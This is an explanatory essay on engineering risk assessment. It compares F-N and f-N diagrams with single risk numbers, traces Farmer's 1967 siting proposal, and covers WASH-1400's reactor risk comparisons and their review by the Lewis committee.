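# Farmer curves and frequency-consequence diagrams compared with single risk numbers

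## What does a frequency-consequence diagram show that a single number hides?

A frequency-consequence diagram plots how often accidents happen against how much harm they do. Engineers and regulators draw these diagrams for nuclear plants, chemical works, dams and flood defences, where the accidents that matter most are rare and can kill many people at once. The most common kind is the F-N curve, which gives, for each number N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. *Accident Risk Assessment*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, also allows N to measure injuries, spilled material or money. The data can come from historical records or from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists accident sequences and estimates the frequency and consequences of each.

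Many engineers define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. This gives one number per hazard, which is easy to rank and to compare with a limit. Jonkman (2007), in a thesis on flood risk, objects that this definition rules out treating risk as a distribution of outcomes. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, explains that a single expected value cannot show whether the harm comes from many small accidents or from a few large, improbable ones. The chapter also gives a broader definition that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981, in which risk is the whole set of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence. A frequency-consequence diagram plots that set.

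### Yearly frequencies and logarithmic axes

The vertical axis shows yearly frequencies. An accident with a frequency of 10⁻² a year happens once in a hundred years on average, or about once a year among a hundred identical plants, but it could still happen tomorrow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists "probability" and "frequency" among the terms that people sometimes misuse. Jonkman explains that a frequency, unlike a probability, can exceed one, since some accidents happen three times a year. The two are interchangeable for values far below one, which includes nearly everything on these diagrams.

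Most of the frequencies are estimates, and some have been poor. Jonkman cites the space shuttle, for which estimates in the 1980s ranged from one loss in 100 flights to one in 100,000. After 113 flights, two shuttles had been lost.

Both axes are usually logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by ten. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres tall, with 10⁻² at the top, a frequency of 10⁻⁶ would be a hundredth of a millimetre above the bottom, too close to see. On a logarithmic axis it is four steps below the top. Readers can misjudge differences if they treat the scale as an ordinary one, because a small gap can stand for a factor of ten. A logarithmic axis also cannot show zero, so the diagram leaves out the most likely outcome in any year, which is that nobody dies.

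### From a list of accidents to a curve

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) includes a worked example of an imaginary dam that can fail in three ways. The bureau is a US federal agency that runs large dams in the western states. An event tree, a branching diagram that follows an accident from its trigger through each later step, divides the three failure modes into twelve sequences. The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of its trigger multiplied by the probability of each later step, given the steps before it. One sequence has a frequency of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year and would kill 34 people, and another has a frequency of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year and would kill 225.

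To get the curve, the analyst sorts all twelve by deaths, worst first, ignoring which failure mode each belongs to. Sequences with the same death toll go together. Then the analyst adds up the frequencies from the worst downward:

| Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency of accidents killing exactly N | Running total: F, accidents killing N or more |
|---|---|---|
| 225 | 1.42 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.42 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 125 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.51 × 10⁻⁵ |
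| 114 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.64 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 82 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.09 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 57 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.82 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 34 | 3.06 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.74 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 15 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.10 × 10⁻⁴ |

The right-hand column is the F-N curve. It starts at the far right of the diagram, at 225 deaths, and rises in steps towards the left. It can never fall, because every accident that kills 100 people also counts as one that kills 50 or more. At N = 100 the curve stands at 5.64 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so this dam kills 100 or more people about once in 18,000 years. The largest step is at 34 deaths, the toll of a typical failure. Roughly one failure in seven would kill more than 100 people, and about one in 29 would kill 225.

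The range from 15 to 225 deaths reflects variation among accidents, but it is easy to mistake for a margin of error. Jonkman describes the usual way to show uncertainty in the estimates themselves, which is to replace the single curve with a family of curves, each representing a level of confidence.

### Separate accidents and cumulative curves

The f-N plot, with a small f, looks much like the F-N plot, but each point shows the frequency and death toll of a single accident or failure mode, without adding in the frequencies of worse ones. For the imaginary dam, the Bureau of Reclamation plots one point for each of the three failure modes and one for the dam as a whole. The first failure mode is plotted at 43 deaths, the frequency-weighted average for sequences that each kill either 34 or 225 people. The rightmost point is at 125 deaths, so someone who saw only this plot would not learn that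 the dam can kill 225.

The point for the whole dam is plotted at 49 deaths, which is again a toll that no sequence produces. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) drop this overall average because a dam "cannot fail in an 'average' manner". A plot that an agency adopted to show risks in more detail can therefore have the same fault as a single number, to a lesser degree.

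The F-N curve also hides information, because the sorting discards the failure modes. The first mode accounts for about two thirds of the dam's expected deaths, and an engineer deciding what to repair needs to know that. The Bureau of Reclamation uses only f-N plots because it found them easier for decision makers to understand, while the US Army Corps of Engineers uses both f-N plots and the F-N curve for the extra information. Elsewhere, F-N charts are the usual choice among authorities that weigh dam risks explicitly, according to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a trade journal on hydropower and dams.

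Confusing an f-N plot with an F-N curve can change whether a plant appears to meet a limit. Suppose a plant has ten separate accident sequences, each of which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year. The regulator tolerates a total frequency of at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year for accidents with 100 or more deaths. On an f-N plot, all ten points fall below that limit. The F-N curve adds their frequencies, which gives 10⁻⁵ a year, twice the limit. An analyst who compared the separate points with a limit meant for the cumulative curve could make almost any plant pass by dividing its accidents into enough sequences.

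### The single numbers

The alternatives to the diagram are point metrics, which express risk as a single number. The most direct is expected deaths per year, the sum of each accident's frequency multiplied by its death toll. The Bureau of Reclamation calls this "annualized life loss", and Haugen and Rausand call it "potential loss of life" in *Risk Assessment*. For the imaginary dam, it is 0.0202, or about two deaths a century.

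Individual risk is the yearly chance that the hazard kills a person at a given place. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, from the same textbook, calculates it as the probability of an accident times the probability that a person there dies if it happens. Someone who faces a yearly flood probability of 10⁻⁴ and a one-in-ten chance of dying in the flood has an individual risk of 10⁻⁵. The number of other people exposed does not affect the result. The chapter illustrates this with a car whose technical faults have a 10⁻⁵ chance per year of killing someone. With 1,000 such cars, the expected toll is one death a century. With ten million, it is 100 deaths a year, though the risk to each driver is the same. The F-N curve addresses societal risk, the risk of accidents that harm many people at once, which individual risk deliberately leaves out.

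Nuclear regulation relies on two further numbers, neither of which measures deaths. Core damage frequency is the estimated yearly frequency of accidents that severely damage a reactor's fuel. The NRC's glossary entry *Core damage frequency* ties it to a reactor's design and operation. Large early release frequency is the estimated yearly frequency of large radioactive releases before anyone can protect the people nearby. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Risk Metrics for Operating New Reactors* (2009) gives the goal for core damage as less than 10⁻⁴ a year and the guideline for large early releases as 10⁻⁵ a year. The institute is the US industry's trade association and was arguing against stricter metrics for new reactors, but its account of what the numbers measure is useful. Core damage frequency stands in for a limit on an individual's risk of a later death from cancer, and large early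 release frequency stands in for a limit on the risk of an early death from radiation.

Core damage frequency and large early release frequency are each like the height of a curve at one point. They give the frequency of accidents that reach at least damaged fuel or at least a large early release, but not the harm that follows, which depends on the wind, the evacuation and the number of people living downwind. The Nuclear Energy Institute reports that large early releases are more than ten times as frequent as releases that cause an early death, because most of them would not coincide with the conditions needed to cause one. Two reactors with the same large early release frequency, one on an empty coast and one beside a city, can therefore have very different F-N curves.

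### Two plants with the same average

Expected deaths per year stand in a closer relation to the curve, because the curve contains them. The rule is

expected deaths per year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

To see why, take an accident that kills 100 people. It counts towards F(1), since it kills at least one person, and towards F(2), F(3) and so on up to F(100). Its frequency therefore enters the sum exactly 100 times, which is the same as multiplying it by its death toll. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* offers a small case to check this on: one accident kills 10 people at 10⁻² a year and another kills 100 at 10⁻³. F is 0.011 for each n from 1 to 10, which adds up to 0.11. It is 0.001 for each of the ninety values from 11 to 100, which adds 0.09. The total is 0.2 deaths a year, as direct multiplication also gives. (People often call this the area under the curve. It is the area only on ordinary axes,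 and the eye cannot judge it on logarithmic ones.)

A frequency-consequence curve can't be recovered from the average number of deaths per year, because infinitely many curves give the same average. For example, suppose one plant's only possible accident kills one person and has a frequency of 10⁻² a year, while another's kills 10,000 people and has a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year. Both plants average 0.01 deaths a year.

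The two plants look very different on the diagram. Plant A's curve is a single point at one death, high on the frequency axis, because its frequency of two or more deaths is zero. Plant B's curve is a flat line four orders of magnitude lower that extends to 10,000 deaths. Over forty years of operation, plant A has about a one-in-three chance of killing somebody, while plant B has a one-in-25,000 chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. A hundred plants like A would kill about one person a year, often enough for inspectors to notice if the estimate were badly wrong. A hundred plants like B would most likely run for a century without a death, and that record would be almost no evidence that the estimate was right.

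Individual risk does not distinguish the plants either. Suppose 10,000 people live around each plant, and the victim at plant A is equally likely to be any of them. Each resident near plant A then has a yearly risk of 10⁻² divided by 10,000, which is 10⁻⁶. The accident at plant B kills every resident, so each one's yearly risk equals the accident's frequency, which is also 10⁻⁶. The frequency of fatal accidents does differ between the plants, but on that measure alone plant A looks 10,000 times worse.

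### Criterion lines and slope

To judge which plant is more acceptable, a regulator or analyst also needs a criterion line, which marks the boundary between tolerable and intolerable risk. The line can be drawn on an f-N plot or an F-N curve, but it expresses a judgement and contains no information about any plant. In the Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines, the line is flat at 10⁻⁴ a year up to ten deaths, then slopes down to 10⁻⁶ at 1,000 deaths. It is flat beyond that because the bureau expects little benefit from reducing such low frequencies further. The bureau uses the line as a guide and does not decide cases on it alone.

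TU Delft gives the general formula for a sloping line:

F(N) = C / Nᵃ

C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill one or more people, and it sets the height of the line. On logarithmic axes the line is straight, and the exponent a gives it a slope of −a. With a = 1, accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, and with a = 2 they must be a hundred times rarer.

Whether plant B passes depends on the exponent a. With C = 10⁻² and a = 1, both plants pass, because plant A lies exactly on the line at one death and plant B lies exactly on it at 10,000. If a = 2, plant A still passes, but the line at 10,000 deaths drops to 10⁻¹⁰, which makes plant B 10,000 times too frequent. TU Delft calls the line with a = 1 risk neutral and the line with a = 2 risk averse. Risk aversion here means treating one accident with many deaths as worse than many accidents with the same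 total number of deaths. Critics dispute whether a steeper line expresses that attitude.

Plants that meet the same "neutral" line, with a = 1, can have very different expected deaths. On an f-N plot, frequency times deaths is the same everywhere along the line, so the line caps the expected deaths from each separate accident. An F-N curve can touch the same line at one point or follow its whole length. Plant B's curve touches it once, and the plant's expected deaths are C, or 0.01 a year. A third plant whose curve followed the line from one death to 10,000 would pass the same test with expected deaths of C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000), nearly ten times as many. If there were no largest possible accident, the sum would be infinite, which becomes a practical problem when analysts fit curves to records of past disasters.

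## What did Farmer propose in 1967, and what was wrong with the rule it replaced?

Early reactor regulators judged a plant by its "maximum credible accident", the worst accident they thought could really happen. The plant had to withstand that accident without exposing people nearby to more than a set dose of radiation. Regulators called anything worse "incredible" and ignored it, so a licence did not depend on estimates of how often accidents would happen.

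The United States wrote a version of this approach into its siting rules in 1962. According to the NRC, its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), set limits of 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a few hundred to the whole body can kill. The applicant assumed a release of radioactive material, calculated the doses at different distances and drew two boundaries around the reactor. A person's dose had to stay within the limits both for two hours at the inner boundary and for the whole accident at the outer one. The nearest large town had to be at least a third farther from the reactor than the outer boundary. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had objected that nobody had reviewed the data thoroughly enough to put such numbers in a regulation.

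This procedure depends entirely on which accidents count as credible. In *A New Treatment of Low Probability Events*, Critchley (1984) gives nuclear engineers' definitions of "credible" and "incredible", neither of which includes a frequency. A credible accident was a sequence of events that could run to completion, though Critchley warns that there were many variants of this definition. An incredible accident needed mechanisms whose existence was beyond reasonable belief.

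F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, objected that accidents range continuously from fairly common to extremely rare, with no sharp boundary between credible and incredible ones. A rule that imposes such a boundary gives full weight to a barely credible accident and none to a slightly less likely one, even if the second would release far more radioactivity.

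Experts disagreed about where the boundary lay, and moved it. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that they had counted on the containment building around a reactor to hold in the radioactivity whatever happened inside, but recognised in 1966 that the molten core of a large new reactor might break through it. In 1969 a consultant warned that reactors might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. All four reactor vendors replied that this was not credible, and General Electric put the odds below one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

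The argument over failed shutdowns is also a problem for Farmer's alternative, which needs a frequency for every accident. In the mid-1960s the AEC obtained one estimate that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, and another that put the yearly frequency between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. Its staff considered both useless. Still, writing the numbers down at least exposes the disagreement, whereas two engineers can both call an accident "incredible" while having in mind frequencies a million times apart.

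### A limit that tightens as releases grow

Farmer presented his alternative, *Siting criteria: a new approach*, at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in Vienna in April 1967. He wanted to analyse "a spectrum of events with associated probabilities and associated consequences" (quoted by Wellock). For each accident, the analyst would estimate how many curies of iodine-131 the reactor would release and how often. Iodine-131 is a radioactive fission product that escapes easily from overheated fuel, and the curie is a unit of radioactivity.

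The diagram plots the frequency of releases, or equivalently the average interval between them, against their size, with both axes logarithmic. Farmer drew a criterion line across it and proposed that every accident should fall below the line. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, a 1981 review by Griesmeyer and Okrent, gives the line's slope as −1.5. If the line permits a release of some size once in 1,000 years, it permits one ten times as large about once in 32,000 years, and one a hundred times as large once in a million years. The line flattened for small releases, which capped the acceptable frequency of even minor ones.

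Frequency multiplied by release is constant along a line with a slope of −1, but on Farmer's steeper line it falls to about a third with every tenfold increase in the release. Wellock explains that Farmer made the line steeper because he believed the public was more averse to one large accident than to many small ones.

Farmer also proposed a single-number limit: a reactor should cause fewer than 0.01 premature deaths a year on average. Plants A and B, the imaginary pair compared earlier, both average exactly 0.01, but a line with Farmer's slope distinguishes them. If the line passes through plant A's point, at one death, the limit for an accident that kills 10,000 people is 10⁻⁸ a year, and plant B's accident frequency is a hundred times that limit.

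Griesmeyer and Okrent report that Bowen argued in 1975 against a stricter standard for large accidents, because nobody could easily demonstrate compliance with very low frequencies. Bowen preferred one limit for all plants, a yearly risk of death of 10⁻⁵ for any individual, with much stronger proof (around 99% confidence) where a disaster was possible. Bowen also thought that after a large accident it would be hard to distinguish bad luck from a risk analysis that had greatly underestimated the danger. A steeper line does not solve this problem, since an analyst can place a badly understood accident below any line by estimating its frequency too low.

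Later British papers redrew the line with a slope of −1, and readers can easily mistake this version for the original. In their 1980 conference paper *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, Beninson and Lindell describe Farmer's 1967 curve as one along which frequency times consequence is constant. That is true of the redrawn line but not of the one Griesmeyer and Okrent describe.

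### From curies to casualties

Farmer's line was the same for every site. To find out how many people might die, the analyst had to follow each release downwind from a particular site, estimate the doses to the people living there and convert those into premature deaths. The site therefore affects whether a reactor meets the limit of 0.01 deaths a year, but not whether it meets Farmer's line.

The calculation also needed a list of accidents. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent, Farmer and his colleagues assumed in their later papers that they could group accidents so that each tenfold band of release size was occupied, up to some largest possible release. If each band contains one accident that lies exactly on the line, the total expected release depends heavily on the line's slope. With a slope of −1, every band adds the same expected release, so six bands give six times as much as one, and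 the total depends on how many bands the analyst includes. With a slope of −1.5, the total never exceeds about one and a half times the contribution of the lowest band.

Beattie (1975), in *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety*, calculated the highest risk to any individual from a reactor that conformed to Farmer's line. Beattie concluded that this risk would be negligible compared with both the risks of everyday life and the collective risk, which adds up the harm to the whole population. Beattie considered the most important collective harms to be deaths from cancer and the loss of production when contamination makes property unusable. Choosing a remote site over a semi-urban one in Britain changed the probability of a given degree of harm by a factor of less than ten.

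Beattie argued from this that society might do better to spend its resources on making other industries safer. The argument depends on the assumption that engineers can make a reactor conform to the line and know that they have done so. The individual risk was calculated from the line, without any evidence about how an actual reactor would behave.

Two other British analysts, Adams and Stone of the Central Electricity Generating Board, had already proposed doing without casualty totals. They spoke at the same Vienna symposium as Farmer. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent's summary, Adams and Stone argued that the number of casualties depends so heavily on the size and conditions of the release that the uncertainty far exceeds any difference the choice of site could make. They wanted to limit only individual risk, and would accept an added risk if it was smaller than the existing differences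 in death rates between England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland. Over a plant's thirty-year life, the risk they had in mind would shorten a nearby resident's life expectancy by about six days on average. Beattie's factor of less than ten gives some support to their point about siting. But individual risk is the same for plants A and B, so a limit on it does not capture the difference that Farmer's slope shows. Adams and Stone also did not explain how a plant's owner would demonstrate compliance.

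### Many accidents below one line

The main technical flaw in Farmer's proposal, as with any limit line on an f-N plot, is that the line tests each accident separately. Farmer dealt with this by assuming that any reactor would have only a few accidents near the line, and that these would cause most of the premature deaths. Other analysts integrated the line, adding up frequency and release along its length, and took the result as a limit on the total risk. Okrent (1975), in *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, pointed out that this can understate the risk, because a great many accidents may lie just below the line.

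Suppose a release would cause an average of 20 premature deaths at some site, and the line permits any one accident of that size at a frequency of at most 10⁻⁴ a year. An accident exactly on the line then adds 20 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.002, expected deaths a year. Three such accidents add 0.006, which is within Farmer's limit of 0.01. Now suppose the plant has forty accident sequences leading to this release, each at half the permitted frequency. Together they add 40 × 20 × 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.04, expected deaths a year, which is four times the limit even though every point on the diagram lies below the line.

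One remedy is to lower the line. Beninson and Lindell explain that, with n possible accidents, a plant is certain to meet a limit on its total expected harm if each accident contributes less than 1/n of that limit. Each of the forty sequences would then have to contribute less than 0.00025 expected deaths a year. AEC staff did something similar during the dispute over failed shutdowns. They aimed for a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year for major accidents and allowed any single scenario a tenth of that. Such a rule needs a fixed number of accidents, but in practice the number depends on how finely the analyst divides them.

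Another option is to ignore the line and compare the sum for all accidents with 0.01. This brings back the single number, and Beninson and Lindell think that expected harm means little when probabilities are very low. Their example, from a German reactor study, is an accident with a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per reactor-year and a collective dose (the sum of the doses to everyone exposed) of at least 420 million man-rem. For 25 reactors, the expected dose is about 0.2 man-rem a year, but the actual dose in any year would be either zero or at least 420 million man-rem.

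That leaves changing what the vertical axis measures. Okrent proposed a density, g(c), defined so that g(c) multiplied by a narrow range of release sizes gives the yearly frequency of all accidents in that range. The total expected release per year is then

R = ∫ c g(c) dc

Dividing an accident into ten parts no longer helps, because all ten fall in the same range and their frequencies add up. A cumulative line, such as a limit on an F-N curve, has the same advantage.

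These readings of the line lead to very different limits, even with the slope held at −1.5:

| Reading of the line | What its height limits | Expected release, for each tenfold step up in size, if the reactor is exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Per accident | Yearly frequency of one accident | Falls to about a third, if every tenfold band has the same number of accidents |
| Density | Yearly frequency per curie of release size | Rises about threefold |
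| Cumulative | Yearly frequency of all releases at least that large | Falls to about a third |

If the line is read as a density per curie, it would allow the largest releases to contribute the most to the total, which is the opposite of what Farmer wanted. A band of large releases spans many more curies than a band of small ones, and the line does not fall steeply enough to offset the difference.

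Published accounts disagree on how to read Farmer's line. Beninson and Lindell argue that it can't be a density, because its axis shows frequency, which has different units. They consider the cumulative reading the only reasonable one for a reactor with many possible accidents, but add that there is then no obvious reason for a slope of −1. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986), in *On Farmer's Line, Probability Density Functions, and Overall Risk*, conclude that Farmer's lines are densities. The per-accident reading has the best support as an account of what Farmer proposed in 1967, because Okrent's letter and the review by Griesmeyer and Okrent both describe a test for one accident at a time. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) plotted its results as cumulative curves, but US guidance for advanced reactors has since returned to plotting sequences one by one.

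## Did WASH-1400's comparison of reactors with dams, air crashes and meteors hold up?

WASH-1400, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), estimated an F-N curve for American reactors and printed it beside curves for dam failures, air crashes, fires, chlorine leaks and meteors, so that readers could compare reactors with dangers they already lived with. Farmer had proposed a limit for reactors to meet, but WASH-1400 left it to "a broader segment of society" to decide how much risk was acceptable.

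The AEC started WASH-1400 in 1972 to estimate the probability of a severe reactor accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. An official study in 1957 had calculated alarming consequences for a worst-case accident. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that the AEC then had no method for realistically estimating the probability of such an accident.

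### From two reactors to a national curve

WASH-1400 analysed two reactors in detail, one of each main American type. The cooling water stays liquid in a pressurised water reactor and turns to steam inside a boiling water reactor. For each plant, the analysts drew event trees that branched wherever a safety system might work or fail.

WASH-1400 used fault trees to estimate how often a system would fail. The analyst starts with the system's failure and traces back to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could have caused it. If two backup pumps must both fail, their failure probabilities multiply, provided that the failures are independent. If either failure is enough, the probabilities roughly add. An analyst can therefore estimate the failure probability of an emergency cooling system that has never failed, as long as similar parts have failed often enough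 elsewhere.

The trees gave a core melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. An appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Calculation of Reactor Accident Consequences* (1975), describes how the team estimated deaths from a core melt. They sorted the possible releases of radioactivity into 15 categories. They combined each category with 90 weather samples from each of six groups of reactor sites, and with the population in each of 16 directions. This gave 15 × 90 × 6 × 16, or about 130,000, hypothetical accidents. The analysts ranked these by death toll to produce a cumulative curve, much as in the example of the imaginary dam. They then averaged the results for the two reactor types and multiplied by 100, the number of plants they expected to be running by about 1980.

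For one reactor, the estimated chance of an accident causing ten or more early deaths (those within about a year) was one in three million per year. The worst accident in the calculation killed 3,300 people, at one in a billion per year. The study set the figures for 100 reactors against other national hazards:

| Hazard in the United States | Average interval between events killing 100 or more | Average interval between events killing 1,000 or more | Main basis of the curve |
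|---|---|---|---|
| Air crashes | 2 years | 2,000 years | Records, plus a modelled crash into a crowd |
| Fires | 7 years | 200 years | Records |
| Explosions | 16 years | 120 years | Worldwide records, scaled to the US |
| Toxic gas | 100 years | 1,000 years | Model of chlorine accidents on railways |
| Hurricanes | 5 years | 25 years | Records |
| Earthquakes | 20 years | 50 years | Records, extended with modelled earthquakes |
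| Meteors | 100,000 years | 1 million years | Model |
| 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1 million years | Model |

WASH-1400 stated in its executive summary that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. It put the uncertainty in the reactor curve at a factor of five either way for frequency and a factor of four either way for deaths.

### Records, extrapolations and models

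The hurricane curve is the simplest. Five hurricanes each killed more than 400 Americans in the 73 years from 1900 to 1972, so the curve shows a frequency of 5/73, or about 0.07 a year, at 400 deaths. The high-death end of the curve is based on a single storm, which killed 6,000 people at Galveston in 1900. The team calculated that a frequency estimated from one event could be about five times too low or twenty times too high.

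Other curves go well beyond the record. The deadliest American earthquake on the study's list killed about 750 people, in San Francisco in 1906, but the team extrapolated to as many as 100,000 deaths with the help of a government study of Los Angeles. For dams they had eight failures since 1889, the worst of which killed about 2,000 people at Johnstown, Pennsylvania. They checked the extrapolation with a short calculation. About 20 large dams stood above substantial populations, each might fail at 10⁻⁴ a year, and perhaps half of such failures would kill 10,000 people:

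20 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 = 10⁻³ a year

Chlorine accidents on the railways had killed one person in fifty years, so WASH-1400 took its chlorine curve from a model of a ruptured tank car losing 90 tons of chlorine. For the meteor curve, it divided a published worldwide estimate by 16, because the United States has about 6% of the earth's land.

WASH-1400 describes its non-nuclear curves as observations "plus some small extrapolation". That is fair for hurricanes and fires but not for meteors, chlorine releases or the largest earthquakes. For events that kill thousands, much of the comparison was therefore between one model and another, so the common complaint that the study compared a modelled risk with observed ones is only partly right.

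The models still relied on different kinds of evidence. A fault tree contains only the causes that analysts listed, so it misses the unforeseen causes behind some accidents in a historical record. There was also no accident record to check any point on the reactor curve against, since the industry had run reactors of this kind for only about 200 reactor-years, without a melt. Rasmussen later defended the study in a popular article, *Nuclear power*, which cites several thousand reactor-years of operation. Even that is far too few to test a curve that predicts less than one accident with early deaths per million reactor-years.

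The comparison also set the combined risk of 100 plants against national totals for other hazards. Counting per installation would have favoured reactors, because each of those 20 dams had an estimated chance of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year of killing 10,000 people, far above anything calculated for a single reactor. The reactor curve matched the one for meteors only because of the number of plants counted. WASH-1400 raised the possibility of 1,000 reactors by 2000, which would lift the curve tenfold if they were no safer than the first hundred. It expected them to be safer, and warned against using the results for more than 100 plants or beyond five to ten years.

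### The cancers left off the diagram

The curves in the executive summary counted only early deaths because, the team said, nobody had comparable data on the long-term effects of fires or dam failures. The team also calculated deaths from cancer, but reported them separately, as a number per year.

This choice affects the comparison considerably. At a frequency of one in a million per reactor per year, the study gives fewer than one early death but 170 cancer deaths a year. The executive summary prints the 170 beside the 17,000 cancer deaths a year that the exposed population of ten million would suffer anyway. Doctors could hardly detect such an increase, but it would last about thirty years and cause roughly 5,000 deaths in all.

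With 100 reactors, an accident on this scale would happen about once in 10,000 years. The study has meteors killing even 1,000 people only once in a million years, so the equivalence between reactors and meteors disappears once cancers count. Reactors still compare well with dams. Interpolating between the study's figures, 100 reactors would cause 10,000 or more cancer deaths about once in 50,000 years, against once in 1,000 years for a dam failure with that toll. The advantage is about fiftyfold, though, and not ten-thousandfold. (Whether a cancer death decades later should weigh as much as a drowning is a separate matter.)

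The averages show the same thing. Early deaths from 100 reactors averaged 0.003 a year. Each year of operation also led to an average of 0.07 cancer deaths a year for thirty years, or about two in total, roughly 700 times the number of early deaths. Both figures are tiny compared with the 115,000 Americans who died in accidents of all kinds each year.

### The critics and the Lewis committee

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study at a time when, according to the campaign group Fairewinds, the federal government was using it as definitive proof that reactors were safe. The union, a group of scientists critical of the nuclear industry, also accused Rasmussen's team of mishandling quality assurance, the checks meant to ensure that a plant matches its design. Opponents of nuclear power also had an argument from NASA's experience with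 fault trees. Bartel reports that NASA had begun to back away from them, because the numbers they gave were so uncertain, at about the time the nuclear industry was adopting them.

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about WASH-1400, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, under Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called WASH-1400 a conscientious and honest effort. They judged its combination of event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use the method more. They also credited the study with the first systematic calculation of delayed cancers and contaminated land.

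The committee was much harder on the numbers. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but was certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It considered the factor of five too small and declined to offer another figure. Lewis agreed in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right and that there was no way to measure whether they were.

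One calculation shows what worried the committee. The analysts needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to enter a boiling water reactor. A single rod fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the failures are independent, the probability for all three is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all the rods, it is 10⁻⁶. Unable to choose, the analysts took the geometric mean:

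√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. The committee wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". But it affected the final result less than the example suggests. NRC staff later estimated, partly from a shutdown system found inoperable during a test in Germany, that failure to shut down was only four to five times as likely as WASH-1400 had estimated.

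Other gaps were easier to fix in principle. The team had applied results from two reactors to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them. The boiling water reactor they studied had an automatic pump shutoff that made one route to a core melt ten times less likely, and many other reactors lacked it. The team also assumed that hospitals across the country would give the victims careful supportive treatment. With minimal treatment, about three times as many would die, which alone takes up most of the stated factor-of-four uncertainty. The committee was also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team claimed. Other errors made the risk look too high. Regulators' habitual caution had influenced many of the inputs, and the team gave operators no credit for improvising, as operators had done during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant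 in Alabama.

Whether the comparison holds under wider error bounds depends on the hazard. For 100 reactors to be as likely as fires to cause 1,000 early deaths, the reactor estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 5,000. For air crashes, the factor is 500. The committee found nothing that points to an overall error that large, although it set no upper limit. The comparison with meteors would fail if the estimate were too low by a factor of ten.

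The committee said the executive summary described the report poorly and understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty. According to the NRC, Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was written as a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should never have been attached to the report.

On 18 January 1979 the Commission accepted these findings. It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It let staff keep using parts of the study where the data were adequate, and it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, though people sometimes suppose that it disowned the whole study. A staff survey in December 1978 had found only three licensing matters to reconsider.

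### Three Mile Island and later estimates

Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had drawn attention to accidents like this. In the pressurised water reactor it analysed, breaks between half an inch and two inches wide contributed about seven times as much to the core melt frequency as large breaks did. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect the study's findings on small leaks and human error. Wellock credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation, and by 1984 the NRC had drafted guidance on using such assessments in regulation.

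The accident supports the study's list of accident sequences better than its estimates of their frequency. The largest American reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years by 1978, so at the study's estimated rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was about 1.5%. That hints that the estimate was too low but, as Bowen had warned, a bad estimate is hard to tell from bad luck. The small release fit the study's view that most core melts would cause no early deaths.

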